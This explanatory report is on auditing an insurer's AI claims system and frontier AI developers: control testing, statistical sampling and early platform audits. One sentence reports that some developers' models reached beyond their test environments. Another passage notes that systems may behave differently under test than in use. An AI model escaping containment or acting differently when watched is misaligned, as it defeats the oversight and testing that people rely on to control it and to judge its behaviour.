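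Auditors don't have to test every control. The PCAOB asks them to pick those that together deal sufficiently with the risk, and they can usually skip controls that duplicate others. Suppose the auditor picks three:

- Release approval: before a new version decides real claims, a manager who did not build it checks its decisions on 300 old claims, and may approve it if at most 6 of them breach the policy terms.
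- Human review of refusals: the nurse checks refusals whose letters mention an emergency, as described earlier.
- Change logging: the insurer's computers record every change to the model, its instructions and its settings, with the date and the name of whoever made it.

Release approval should prevent errors, and the nurse's review should detect them. The log is needed to show that the manager approved every version that ran, though it neither prevents nor detects errors itself.

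### Judging the design

A control is well designed if it would stop or catch material errors when competent staff follow it. All three of the insurer's controls have design problems, and no one has yet checked whether the staff follow them.

Even a manager who follows the release rule faithfully will sometimes approve a bad version by chance. A version with a true breach rate of 3% would make Claim A false if it ran all year, but about 20% of the time it would produce 6 or fewer breaches in 300 decisions and be approved. The insurer could fix this with a larger test set or a stricter limit. Neither would help much with Claim B, whose failures are far too rare for this test to catch reliably.

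A more serious flaw is that the nurse reviews only those refusals where the letter mentions an emergency. If the system refuses 15,000 claims a year and 2,000 of the letters mention an emergency, nobody looks at the other 13,000 refusals. A doctor who writes "sudden weakness on the left side" has described a possible stroke, but a keyword search would miss it. The problem is worse if the claims system itself decides which letters mention an emergency, because the same misreading can then cause a wrongful refusal and keep it from the nurse. An auditor can discover this by asking how letters reach the nurse's queue, without knowing how the model works.

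The auditor needs to know whether the engineers who make changes can also edit the log of them, and whether the log covers changes made outside the company. If the insurer uses the language model over the internet, its log may include only the changes that the supplier announces.

### Testing whether the controls operated

A well-designed control may not operate in practice. To test whether it did, the auditor questions staff, watches them work, inspects documents and repeats the control independently.

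To test release approval, the auditor should start from the servers' record of which versions ran and look for an approval for each. Starting from the file of approvals would not reveal unapproved releases, because every release in that file has an approval. If the servers show 14 changes during the year and the file holds 12 approvals, the auditor has two exceptions to explain. The auditor should also check that each approval came before the release, since one signed a week later could not have prevented it.

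To test the log, the auditor needs information from outside it. One option is a digital fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from a file. If anyone alters the file, its fingerprint will almost certainly change. The auditor can take fingerprints of the model and its instructions on several dates and check that every difference matches a change recorded in the log.

The nurse's review is harder to test, because a ticked box doesn't show that the nurse read the letter. The auditor can ask a second nurse to judge the same letters without seeing the first nurse's verdicts. The auditor can also check how long each review took, since a nurse who clears a five-page letter in 20 seconds probably didn't read it. Sample size matters here too, because if the nurses skipped 5% of their reviews, a sample of 25 would contain no skipped reviews about 28% of the time.

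Under AS 2201, a control can be effective even if it sometimes fails, and concluding that a control does not work generally takes less evidence than concluding that it does. The period the evidence must cover depends on how the auditor will use it. An opinion on the controls applies to a single date, so evidence from part of the year can be enough. An auditor who relies on the controls to do less direct testing of a full year's decisions needs evidence that they operated throughout that year.

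### Why one test can be enough for ordinary software

Software doesn't get tired or distracted, so auditors test automated controls much less than human ones. They commonly try one example of each kind of transaction. The PCAOB also permits benchmarking, in which the auditor tests a wholly automated control in one year and relies on it in later years without repeating the test. The auditor has to verify that the control has not changed and keep testing the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations.

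Suppose a program rejects any claim for treatment after the policy's end date. An auditor can test it with one claim for treatment before that date and one for treatment after it. If the program handles both correctly, it will very probably handle the next 10,000 correctly too, because the same few lines of code compare the treatment date with the end date every time.

This reasoning needs fixed code, since a test of last month's program is no evidence about a different program. It also needs deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input. A language model in commercial use may be neither fixed nor deterministic. The insurer could freeze the version and switch off the random draws, but testing one case would still not be enough. The date rule treats all late claims alike, so testing one late claim shows how the program treats the rest. A frozen language model will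 give the same decision on the same letter every time, but no short rule ensures that it will treat a different letter in the same way.

A system that errs in 2% of cases passes a single randomly chosen test 98% of the time, so a pass raises the odds that the auditor is examining a perfect system, rather than one with this error rate, by a factor of only 1/0.98, or about 1.02. The faulty system passes ten tests in a row 82% of the time. The auditor therefore needs a sample like the 149 decisions calculated earlier, just as for human work.

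Benchmarking could still be of some use. The PCAOB warns that an automated control may depend on related files, tables, data and parameters, and gives the example of an interest calculation that relies on a table of rates. In the claims system, the equivalents are the model's parameters, its instructions and the policy documents it uses. If fingerprints show that all of these are unchanged, the auditor might carry forward last year's measured error rate as evidence, but only if this year's claims resemble last year's. A model that did well on claims for broken bones may do badly on letters about a new illness that contain unfamiliar terms.

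### Grading the deficiencies

The PCAOB divides control deficiencies by severity. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A significant deficiency is less severe but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting. The auditor cannot call the company's internal control effective if it has even one material weakness.

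Severity depends on how likely the controls are to fail and how large the resulting error could be, and not on whether an error has actually occurred. The auditor also considers compensating controls, which can make up for a weak one if they are precise enough to catch a material error. At the insurer, the quality team might compensate for a weak release approval. The grades could look like this:

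| Finding | Claim A: at most 2% breaches | Claim B: wrongful refusals of urgent treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Two of 14 changes had no approval | Significant deficiency, if the quality team catches enough breaches | Material weakness |
| Nurses see only refusals whose letters mention an emergency | Deficiency | Material weakness |
| The log omits the supplier's changes | Significant deficiency in combination with the missing approvals | Adds to the material weakness in approvals |

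The same finding is more serious for Claim B because a single extra error can make that claim false, and a quality team that misses 40% of errors is not precise enough to prevent this. The auditor can conclude this without finding a single wrongful refusal, which is an advantage over sampling, since a sample would probably contain none and leave everyone reassured. But even if all three controls were excellent, the auditor couldn't infer that fewer than 1 decision in 100,000 goes wrong.

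### Controls at a supplier

The insurer did not build the language model, so some of the important controls belong to another company. Financial auditors face the same problem when a client hires a contractor to run its payroll, and they often rely on a report by the contractor's auditor. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, distinguishes two such reports (CAQ, 2022). A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect the client's financial reporting. A SOC 2 report is meant for a wider range of readers and may cover the contractor's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

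Under AS 2201, a report that describes the contractor's controls without testing their operation is not evidence that they worked. The auditor must also check which period and services the report covers, and whether its conclusions depend on customers having controls of their own. For example, the conclusions in a supplier's report might hold only if each customer tests new model versions before using them. If the insurer doesn't do this, the report gives it little assurance.

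ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires policies, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risks and impacts, and continual improvement, and a company can be certified as meeting these requirements. A supplier could have both this certificate and a flawless SOC 2 report while its model misread 5% of doctors' letters. The documents are useful evidence of who can alter the model and how the company handles problems, but neither normally measures how accurately the model reads the letters.

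### What tests of controls are good for

Despite these gaps, tests of controls are worth doing. Checking 14 releases against a file of approvals might take an afternoon, whereas directly testing 149 decisions requires two assessors for each decision and sometimes a third. Tests of controls also expose negligence, such as managers routinely signing approvals without opening the test results, which is worth knowing about even in a year when the system happened to do well.

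Controls can also reveal problems in periods and cases that a sample missed. Suppose a faulty version ran for three days in August and decided 800 claims. A random sample of 149 from the year's 100,000 decisions would include none of those 800 about 30% of the time, and otherwise would usually include only one or two. With a complete log, the auditor could spot the version immediately and examine those three days separately.

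The PCAOB acknowledges that staff can collude and managers can override controls, so it requires some direct testing of every relevant part of the accounts, however good the controls appear. A learned system also needs direct testing because every approval and review can be carried out perfectly and the breach rate could still be 1%, or even 10% if the checks target the wrong things.

### The first audits of online platforms

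The EU's Digital Services Act has given auditors a chance to try these methods on recommender systems and advertising. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four of the first audit reports, which appeared in late 2024 and covered August 2023 to June 2024. Ernst & Young (EY) audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers compared the methods, evidence and conclusions that the auditors reported on three legal provisions.

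| Provision | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can choose how the recommender system works | Compared its output before and after a change of options | Checked that the options were available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| No advertising based on profiling to users who are minors with "reasonable certainty" | Reported validating how the platform sorts minors from adults | Accepted the user's stated age as reasonable certainty | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors and left age detection unexamined |
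| No advertising based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation | Found that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Relied on the contractual responsibility for data used in campaigns | Tested that the system blocked advertisements with forbidden keywords |

The effect of the second provision depends heavily on how "reasonable certainty" is defined. Once it means the age that users give, a 13-year-old who enters a false year of birth counts as an adult, and the platform can show that child profiled advertising even when every control works perfectly. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, showed no advertisements to users it identified as minors. This kept profiled advertising from those users, but the difficult part is identifying them.

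Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* gives a likely reason for this approach. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and its report on Facebook left Meta to define ambiguous terms. EY was therefore checking Meta's compliance with Meta's own reading of the law.

EY reported that it had validated YouTube's sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but published neither a method nor a figure, so readers can't tell how accurate the sorting was. On a platform with 10 million users under 18, recognising 95% of them instead of 99% would miss another 400,000 children.

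The checks on sensitive advertising also tested whether a rule was in place, not its effect. An advertiser who cannot select "diabetes" may still be able to reach mostly people with diabetes by combining permitted interests. Solarova and colleagues point out that neither a list of permitted options nor a keyword filter would reveal this.

The study also found that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted to a lack of evidence, while the other platforms received positive conclusions despite comparable difficulties. This is troubling because it suggests that a platform loses its clean report when its auditor is candid. But the evidence is thin. The study compares only two firms, and one of them wrote three of the four reports, so the contrast may just reflect different habits at EY and KPMG.

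The study is also limited because Solarova and colleagues had only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain the missing accuracy figures. They could not check whether the auditors did what they described, and later rounds of audits may be better. But outside readers must also rely on the public versions, and a conclusion with no supporting figure gives them little reason for confidence.

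Solarova and colleagues argue that traditional auditing checks controls at one moment, which works for stable systems but cannot work for algorithms that keep changing. This seems too strong. Under AS 2201, an auditor who relies on controls for a whole period must have evidence that they operated throughout it, and an auditor could test a recommender system every month. A better objection is that a control's success in March is weaker evidence that it works in April if the system has changed.

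According to Holznagel, the European rules require auditors to go beyond paperwork and perform substantive analytical procedures that extend to algorithmic systems, as well as tests where reasonable doubts remain. Holznagel argues that auditors should not use that condition to avoid testing recommender systems, because researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have already supplied plenty of grounds for doubt about them, and that auditors may always test more than the minimum.

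EY's report on YouTube expressly gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithmic systems, and Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. Several auditors also declined to reach conclusions on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. But FTI Consulting, which audited X, assessed the platform's handling of risks to society during such an investigation and reported seeing no evidence of robust and effective risk assessments. So the failure was at least partly due to the auditors' choices.

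Solarova and colleagues propose adding automated accounts that imitate users. In their example, one set of accounts poses as users aged 14 to 17 and another as users aged 18 to 25 with the same interests. Each account watches videos for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the auditor counts how many advertisements match its interests. This would test the platform's behaviour directly, but the decision rule needs changing. They would conclude that the platform profiles minors unless the younger accounts see significantly fewer matching advertisements. With only a few accounts, even a large difference may not be statistically significant, so a platform that does not profile minors could easily fail the test. The researchers also acknowledge that such audits are technically demanding, use rather artificial behaviour and have proved hard to replicate.

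Public auditors have examined algorithms in a similar way and been more critical. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine systems against a framework covering governance, data and models, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Only three met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. An auditor can find many of these failings, such as a former employee's password that still works, without measuring how often an algorithm is wrong.

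### Controls audits at AI companies

The same choice between testing controls and testing behaviour now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that outside checks mostly cover specific model capabilities and security certificates. They saw little evidence that anyone checks whether the companies follow their own safety frameworks as a whole.

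They propose an internal audit department that reports to the board. The company would be checking itself, so this would not be a full audit, but an outside auditor can use the work if the people who did it are competent and objective. The department could work at three levels. Model-level audits test what a model does, for example whether its filters block dangerous answers. System-level audits cover the controls around the model, such as access, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits check who makes decisions and whether the board receives the information it needs.

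Gomez and colleagues judge model-level audits to be the most direct but also the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, because new models and new ways of tricking them keep appearing. They consider governance audits the cheapest and the slowest to go out of date. The ranking is based on judgment rather than measured costs, but it fits the claims system, where a file of approvals is easier to check than how a model reads letters.

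Audits at the cheaper levels miss some problems. A system-level audit can establish whether the company would notice when a user tricks a model into breaking its rules, but not how often such tricks succeed. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the limits of governance audits with the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. The company had risk registers and written incident policies, but it did not fix known vulnerabilities, and attackers exploited them. They therefore suggest combining the levels and auditing them at different frequencies. Annual reviews may suit governance, but major models appear roughly every 110 days, so the results of a yearly model test could describe a model that the company has already replaced.

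In September 2026, several developers promised something close to this arrangement when executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signing followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The National Law Review describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and an independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

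The accord is voluntary and originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in early December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

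Only the first layer clearly calls for checks of behaviour, and the company itself carries them out. The external auditor must assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Read literally, this doesn't include assessing whether they are well designed. If a company intends to test its models for cyberattacks with ten easy exercises, and does so on schedule, its control operates as intended. An auditor could interpret the task more broadly, and the mention of an "evaluator" allows direct tests of the models, but the text doesn't require them.

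The December statement makes the auditor's role less clear. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that the companies will form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor who does the monitoring becomes part of the control and can no longer judge it independently. For financial audits, AS 2201 explicitly excludes the auditor's own procedures from the company's internal control.

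The National Law Review notes that the accord also lacks standards for the auditors' methods, qualifications and independence, and does not require anyone to publish the results. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues for rules from an auditor's point of view, partly because a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each year, an outside auditor evaluates whether the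 company has substantially complied with the law, assesses its internal controls and identifies material deviations. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text that preceded the final version, mainly calls for an audit of controls and compliance. It calls for a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior staff and given them real authority, but does not require the auditor to test a model. The company must describe in its framework how it tests for dangerous capabilities and uses outside evaluators, so the auditor has to check that those tests took place, but not necessarily repeat them.

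The section of the law that the auditor must examine also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they make them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This provision could lead the auditor beyond the controls to the model itself. If a developer states that its model cannot give expert help with making a biological weapon, records of meetings and approvals can show that the company had grounds for saying so, but somebody has to test the model to find out whether the statement is true.

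## Testing the system's output by sampling

To find out how often the claims system's decisions breach the policy terms, the auditor has to compare actual decisions with the terms, because tests of controls cannot show this. Checking all 100,000 decisions at 15 minutes each would take one assessor 25,000 hours, or about 14 working years, so the auditor checks a sample. Accountants call this attribute sampling when the auditor checks whether each item has some property, such as a breach.

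### How many decisions to check

Suppose that a share p of all decisions breach the terms. One decision drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor sets p at the tolerable error rate and makes n large enough that a system this bad would rarely produce an error-free sample:

(1 − p)^n ≤ risk

The risk is the detection risk the auditor has already chosen. For Claim A, p is 0.02 and the risk is 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3, so the auditor needs 149 error-free decisions.

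For a risk of 5%, n is about 3/p, because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three and mostly use it in reverse. If n cases contain no errors, the error rate is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, 300 error-free decisions support a rate of at most 1%, while supporting Claim B would take about 300,000, or three years of decisions.

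The PCAOB notes that the size of the population has virtually no effect on the sample size unless the population is very small, so 149 decisions would also be enough for an insurer with 100 million claims.

Requiring an error-free sample can fail a good system, because even good systems make some mistakes. The auditor can allow one error by drawing more cases. The condition then becomes (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ risk, which requires 236 decisions when p is 2% and the risk is 5%. Every plan in the table passes a system with a 2% breach rate at most 5% of the time, but the plans with larger samples are less likely to fail a system whose breach rate is well below 2%.

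| Errors allowed | Decisions needed | Chance of passing if 1% are breaches | Chance of passing if 0.5% are breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 22% | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 32% | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 39% | 79% |

So an insurer with a good system has a reason to pay for a larger sample. The auditor must choose the plan before seeing any results, because moving to the next row after finding an error gives a bad system a second chance to pass.

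Financial auditors often use much smaller samples. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large international firms. For tests of controls, the firms' usual settings implied samples of 22 to 59 items, because they tolerated failure rates of 5 to 10% and wanted 90 to 95% confidence. Tolerating those rates can be reasonable for a control. As the PCAOB points out, a payment without the required approval may still be proper, so errors are usually rarer than control failures. But Claim A is about breaches of the policy terms, and every breach is an error. A system that breached the terms in 5% of its decisions would pass a 22-item test 32% of the time.

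### When the sample contains errors

Suppose the assessors find 3 breaches in 149 decisions. The best estimate of the breach rate is 3/149, or about 2%, which is right at the limit. The upper bound is the rate at which a sample this size would contain 3 or fewer breaches only 5% of the time. That rate is about 5.1%, so the sample does not support Claim A.

The sample doesn't show that Claim A is false either. A system with a breach rate of 1% would produce 3 or more breaches in 149 decisions about 19% of the time. The PCAOB gives a similar example with a tolerable rate of 5% and a sample of 60. A sample with no failures may be good enough, but two failures may be too many, even though two in 60 is only 3.3%.

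The auditor should also find out what caused the errors. According to *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the sampling standard of Britain's Financial Reporting Council, errors may share a feature such as a location or a period, and the auditor may then examine every item with that feature. If all three breaches involved handwritten letters, the auditor could ask for a review of every claim with a handwritten letter.

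The three breaches should count, though the insurer might argue that they were flukes. The FRC allows auditors to treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances" and with a high degree of certainty that it is unrepresentative. Practice may be looser. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that it bans such exclusions, while another said only that they happened less than half the time. The temptation to exclude errors is probably greater with software, because engineers can often find and fix a specific cause for each one. But the decisions outside the sample contain errors with specific causes too, and nobody has looked for those.

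Missing evidence also counts against the insurer, which could otherwise improve its results by losing files. If the insurer cannot produce the doctor's letter for a sampled claim, and the auditor has no other way to check the decision, the FRC requires the auditor to treat that decision as an error.

### Sampling by group and by value

A simple random sample may contain very few examples of an important kind of case. If 10,000 of the 100,000 claims are complex ones with long medical histories, a sample of 149 would include only about 15 of them. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the population into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately.

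For example, the auditor checks 200 of the 90,000 routine decisions and finds 2 breaches, then checks 200 of the 10,000 complex decisions and finds 12. The estimated breach rates are 1% for routine decisions, or 900 breaches, and 6% for complex decisions, or 600 breaches. The total is 1,500 breaches, or 1.5% of all decisions. Pooling the samples would give 14 breaches in 400, or 3.5%, which is far too high because the auditor deliberately oversampled complex decisions. The 1.5% is an estimate, and its upper bound is above 2%. Sampling the two groups separately also shows that breaches are much more common among complex decisions, which an overall average would hide.

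When the audited claim is about money, auditors often use monetary-unit sampling, in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its value. Christensen and colleagues found that it was the dominant method for direct tests of accounts. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* (National Academies Press) traces it to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, whose work on it began in the late 1950s. Most items in an account are correct, so a sample may contain no errors at all. The usual formula for a margin of error depends on how much the errors in the sample vary, so a sample with no errors gives a margin of zero, as if the auditor were certain.

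Stringer's solution, developed with Frederick Stephan of Princeton, was to sample dollars rather than items. The auditor lines up all the dollars in the account, picks some at random and examines the items that contain them. For each item, the auditor records the taint, meaning the error as a share of the recorded value. The National Academies Press gives an example of an account with five items:

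| Item | Recorded value | Overstatement | Taint | Position in the line of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | $30 | 10% | 1–300 |
| 2 | $800 | $40 | 5% | 301–1,100 |
| 3 | $600 | $60 | 10% | 1,101–1,700 |
| 4 | $200 | $50 | 25% | 1,701–1,900 |
| 5 | $100 | $100 | 100% | 1,901–2,000 |

Suppose the auditor wants two draws from this $2,000 account. The auditor picks a random dollar in the first $1,000 and then takes the dollar $1,000 after it. If the first is dollar 400, the second is dollar 1,400. These fall in items 2 and 3, so the auditor examines those items. Their average taint is 7.5%, so the estimated overstatement is 7.5% of $2,000, or $150, while the true overstatement is $280.

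If the auditor repeated this with every possible starting point, the estimates would average exactly $280. But 70% of the starting points give $150 or $200, 20% give $300, and the 10% that reach item 5 give $1,050. Most samples therefore underestimate the error, and a few greatly overestimate it. *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing* (Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, 2020) explains that this lopsidedness makes upper bounds based on the bell curve too low more often than they should be.

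Auditors commonly use the Stringer bound instead. Suppose customers claimed $50 million in total and the auditor draws 149 of those dollars. If none of them falls in a claim with an error, the upper bound is 1.99% of the total, or about $1 million, by the same formula as before. If one draw has a taint of 25%, the auditor raises the bound by a quarter of the difference between 1.99% and 3.14%, the bound for one full error. The result is 2.28%, or $1.14 million. Berger and colleagues report that the bound is usually much larger than the true error, so auditors who use it may reject sound accounts. They propose a tighter bound, but it generally can't be calculated for an error-free sample, the case Stringer set out to solve.

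If the auditor of the claims system applies monetary-unit sampling to the dollars that the insurer paid, a refused claim has a value of $0 and no chance of selection, so the sample can never contain a wrongful refusal. Sampling from the dollars that customers claimed solves this, but the method is still more likely to select expensive treatments, and cost is a poor guide to harm. Claim A is about the number of decisions, so giving each decision an equal chance of selection, or stratifying the sample, is more suitable.

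### Looking at the results along the way

The calculations so far assume that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and evaluates the results once. A system with a 2% breach rate passes the 149-case test 4.9% of the time. If the insurer could demand a fresh sample after every failure, up to ten samples in all, the system would pass about 40% of the time. Repeated tests during year-round monitoring will also eventually raise a false alarm about a good system.

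Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that stays valid however often the auditor looks. The auditor imagines starting with $1 and betting that the system treats two groups differently. In each round, the auditor sees one decision from each group, scored 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and the money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (score for group 1 − score for group 2)

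The auditor chooses the stake λ before seeing the two decisions, using only earlier results. If both groups have the same approval rate, the bets neither gain nor lose money on average, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every decision, stop on reaching $20 and conclude that the system is unfair, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the system is unfair, a good betting strategy makes the money grow exponentially.

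Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on credit, census and health insurance data. An ordinary test, repeated on each new batch of data, raised far too many false alarms, and correcting for the repetition made it slower to detect unfairness. The betting test kept false alarms within its set limit and was nearly always the fastest at a given false-alarm rate. It also works when the system changes during the audit, and when some cases are more likely to be drawn than others, provided the auditor knows or can estimate those probabilities.

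However, this test starts from the assumption that the system is fair. Failing to reach $20 doesn't prove fairness, since the auditor may have stopped too soon. To support a claim, an auditor has to bet against its opposite, which for Claim A is a breach rate of 2% or more. An auditor who expects a rate of about 0.5% could multiply the money by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, after each sound decision and by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25, after each breach. If the true rate is 2% or more, these bets make no money on average.

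The auditor would reach $20 after 198 sound decisions in a row, and each breach would require about 92 more. In exchange for testing this many decisions, the auditor can look at the results at any time and survive an error. The ordinary error-free sample is the extreme version of the same bet. It multiplies the money by 1/0.98 after each sound decision and reaches $20 after 149, but a single breach loses all the money.

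Election officials face a similar problem when they check a machine count against paper ballots. They can use a risk-limiting audit, which caps the chance of confirming a wrong outcome. They draw ballots at random until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand.

In one version, if the reported result is 55% to 45%, the officials start with $1 and multiply it by 1.1 for each ballot for the reported winner and by 0.9 for each ballot for the loser. They confirm the result if the amount reaches $20. If the race was really a tie, or the loser won, they will confirm the reported result at most 5% of the time. If the reported result is right, they need about 600 ballots on average to confirm it. For a result of 51% to 49%, with the multipliers adjusted to match, they need about 15,000. *Conservative statistical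 post-election audits* (2008) recommends combining a basic check, such as the 1% sample that California law required, with rules for enlarging the sample wherever the margin or the discrepancies leave the outcome in doubt.

Audits of computations can use the same approach, but here too the required sample grows steeply as the breach rate nears the limit. Showing that a system with a breach rate of 1.9% satisfies Claim A would take an enormous sample. If the sample is inconclusive, election officials can always do a full count, but an auditor who can't check all 100,000 decisions has to withhold the clean opinion.

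*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines this approach with sampling by value. An AI system first scores each transaction for how wrong it is likely to be. Human auditors then check transactions drawn at random until the range for the total error is narrow enough. The probability of drawing a transaction can depend on its value and score. Accurate scores reduce the number of human checks, and the method gives little weight to scores that turn out to be useless. Either way, the guarantee comes from the random draws and the human checks, so the auditor can use an AI system without having to trust it.

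### When the calculations fail

The auditor must draw the sample from a complete list because, as the PCAOB observes, sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones. Suppose the claims system crashed on 1,000 claims, so they never got a decision and do not appear in its log. If 1.2% of the logged claims are breaches and all the missing claims also count as breaches, the true rate is about 2.2%. As with the release approvals, the auditor can test for gaps by starting from another source, such as the post room's record of incoming forms.

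The draws must also be random. All six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues allowed auditors to select items haphazardly, meaning without any particular system, in some direct tests, and three did not require a larger sample to compensate. People who pick haphazardly may avoid thick files or favour the top of a list, and no formula can correct for that bias if it hasn't been measured. Auditors have no good reason to select haphazardly from a computerised log, since a spreadsheet can draw a random sample in seconds.

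A system may behave differently in tests than in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test, and Vadlamani and colleagues cite the scandal as a warning about tests before release. The simplest protection is to sample decisions that the system made for real customers before anyone chose them for checking. A new version that isn't yet in service has made no such decisions, so the auditor can instead mix test claims with real ones so that the system has no obvious way to tell them apart.

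Clustered errors are harmless if the auditor draws each decision separately from the full list. They become a problem when the auditor draws whole batches or writes ten variants of one test letter. If the system handles all ten variants alike, they provide little more evidence than one letter. The choice of what to count as one observation can greatly change the estimated limit on the error rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested whether an automated evaluator detected signals where none existed. It found no false detections in 20 components, which put the upper bound on the false-detection rate at 13.9%. Counting each component separately under each test condition gave none in 54, and a bound of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety conclusion on the 20 components, which is more cautious because results for the same component are probably related.

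Finally, the assessors have to recognise errors. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine every item and still miss errors in the documents. If the assessors catch only 80% of breaches, a system with a 2% breach rate appears to have a rate of 1.6%. A 95% chance of finding at least one breach then requires (1 − 0.016)^n ≤ 0.05, which raises the sample size from 149 to 186.

The auditor can estimate the 80% catch rate by planting known breaches among the cases. If the assessors catch 40 of 50, their true catch rate could still be as low as about 68%, and the auditor would then need to sample 219 cases. Planted breaches may also be easier to spot than real ones, especially if a language model does the checking, because it may misread the same letters as the model inside the claims system.

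Assessors can also report errors that aren't there. If an assessor wrongly reports a breach in 1% of sound decisions, even a perfect system will fail the 149-case test 78% of the time. Checking every reported breach a second time removes most of these false reports, but it doesn't find the breaches that the assessor missed.

### Sampling in the platform audits

European rules require auditors of large online platforms to use a representative sample and to justify its size and the sampling method. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compares how sampling was handled in the first reports under the Digital Services Act, including both the platforms' own risk assessments and the outside audits.

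EY described its sampling in the most detail. According to its report on Facebook, it tested 25 items when the population was larger than 250, and 10% of smaller populations, with a minimum of 5. If a sample of 25 contained an exception, EY tested at least 15 more items. KPMG said that it drew random samples and took larger ones for riskier controls. Deloitte used both statistical and non-statistical samples. It mentioned mathematical models for setting the sample size but did not name them or explain when it relied on judgment. Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia, reported only non-statistical methods.

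An error-free sample of 25 shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is at most 11.3%. On a platform that makes a million moderation decisions, more than 110,000 could still be wrong. Extending the sample after one exception makes the test more lenient, even though the auditor checks more items. Suppose an auditor passes a control if the first 25 items are clean, or if they contain one exception and the next 15 are clean. A control with a failure rate of 11.3% would pass about 8% of the time, compared with 5% if the auditor tested only 25 items and allowed no exceptions.

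Samples of this size are normal for checking whether staff followed a procedure, especially when other evidence supports the same conclusion, but they are too small to be the main evidence of how an algorithm treats posts. Sekwenz and colleagues also found that EY's reports did not explain which properties the auditors tested in the samples or which risks those properties related to, so readers can't always tell what the auditors meant to establish with the 25 items.

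Some platforms had more ambitious methods than their auditors. Snapchat's risk assessment describes daily random samples of content, with confidence intervals and a 5% margin of error. If that means five percentage points, it is too coarse to measure a kind of post that makes up 1% of the total, but Snapchat at least discloses the margin. To estimate how many violations its automated systems miss, YouTube uses what it calls "statistically significant samples", but it does not give their size.

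Platforms are also hard to sample because their content disappears. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research that found about 2% of posts became unavailable each month over the first 18 months, or roughly a third in total. Platforms delete some of these posts for breaking the rules, so a sample of what remains will understate the original problem. To judge the moderation itself, an auditor needs a sample taken before moderation, which shows what users tried to post, and another taken afterwards, which shows what the moderators missed.

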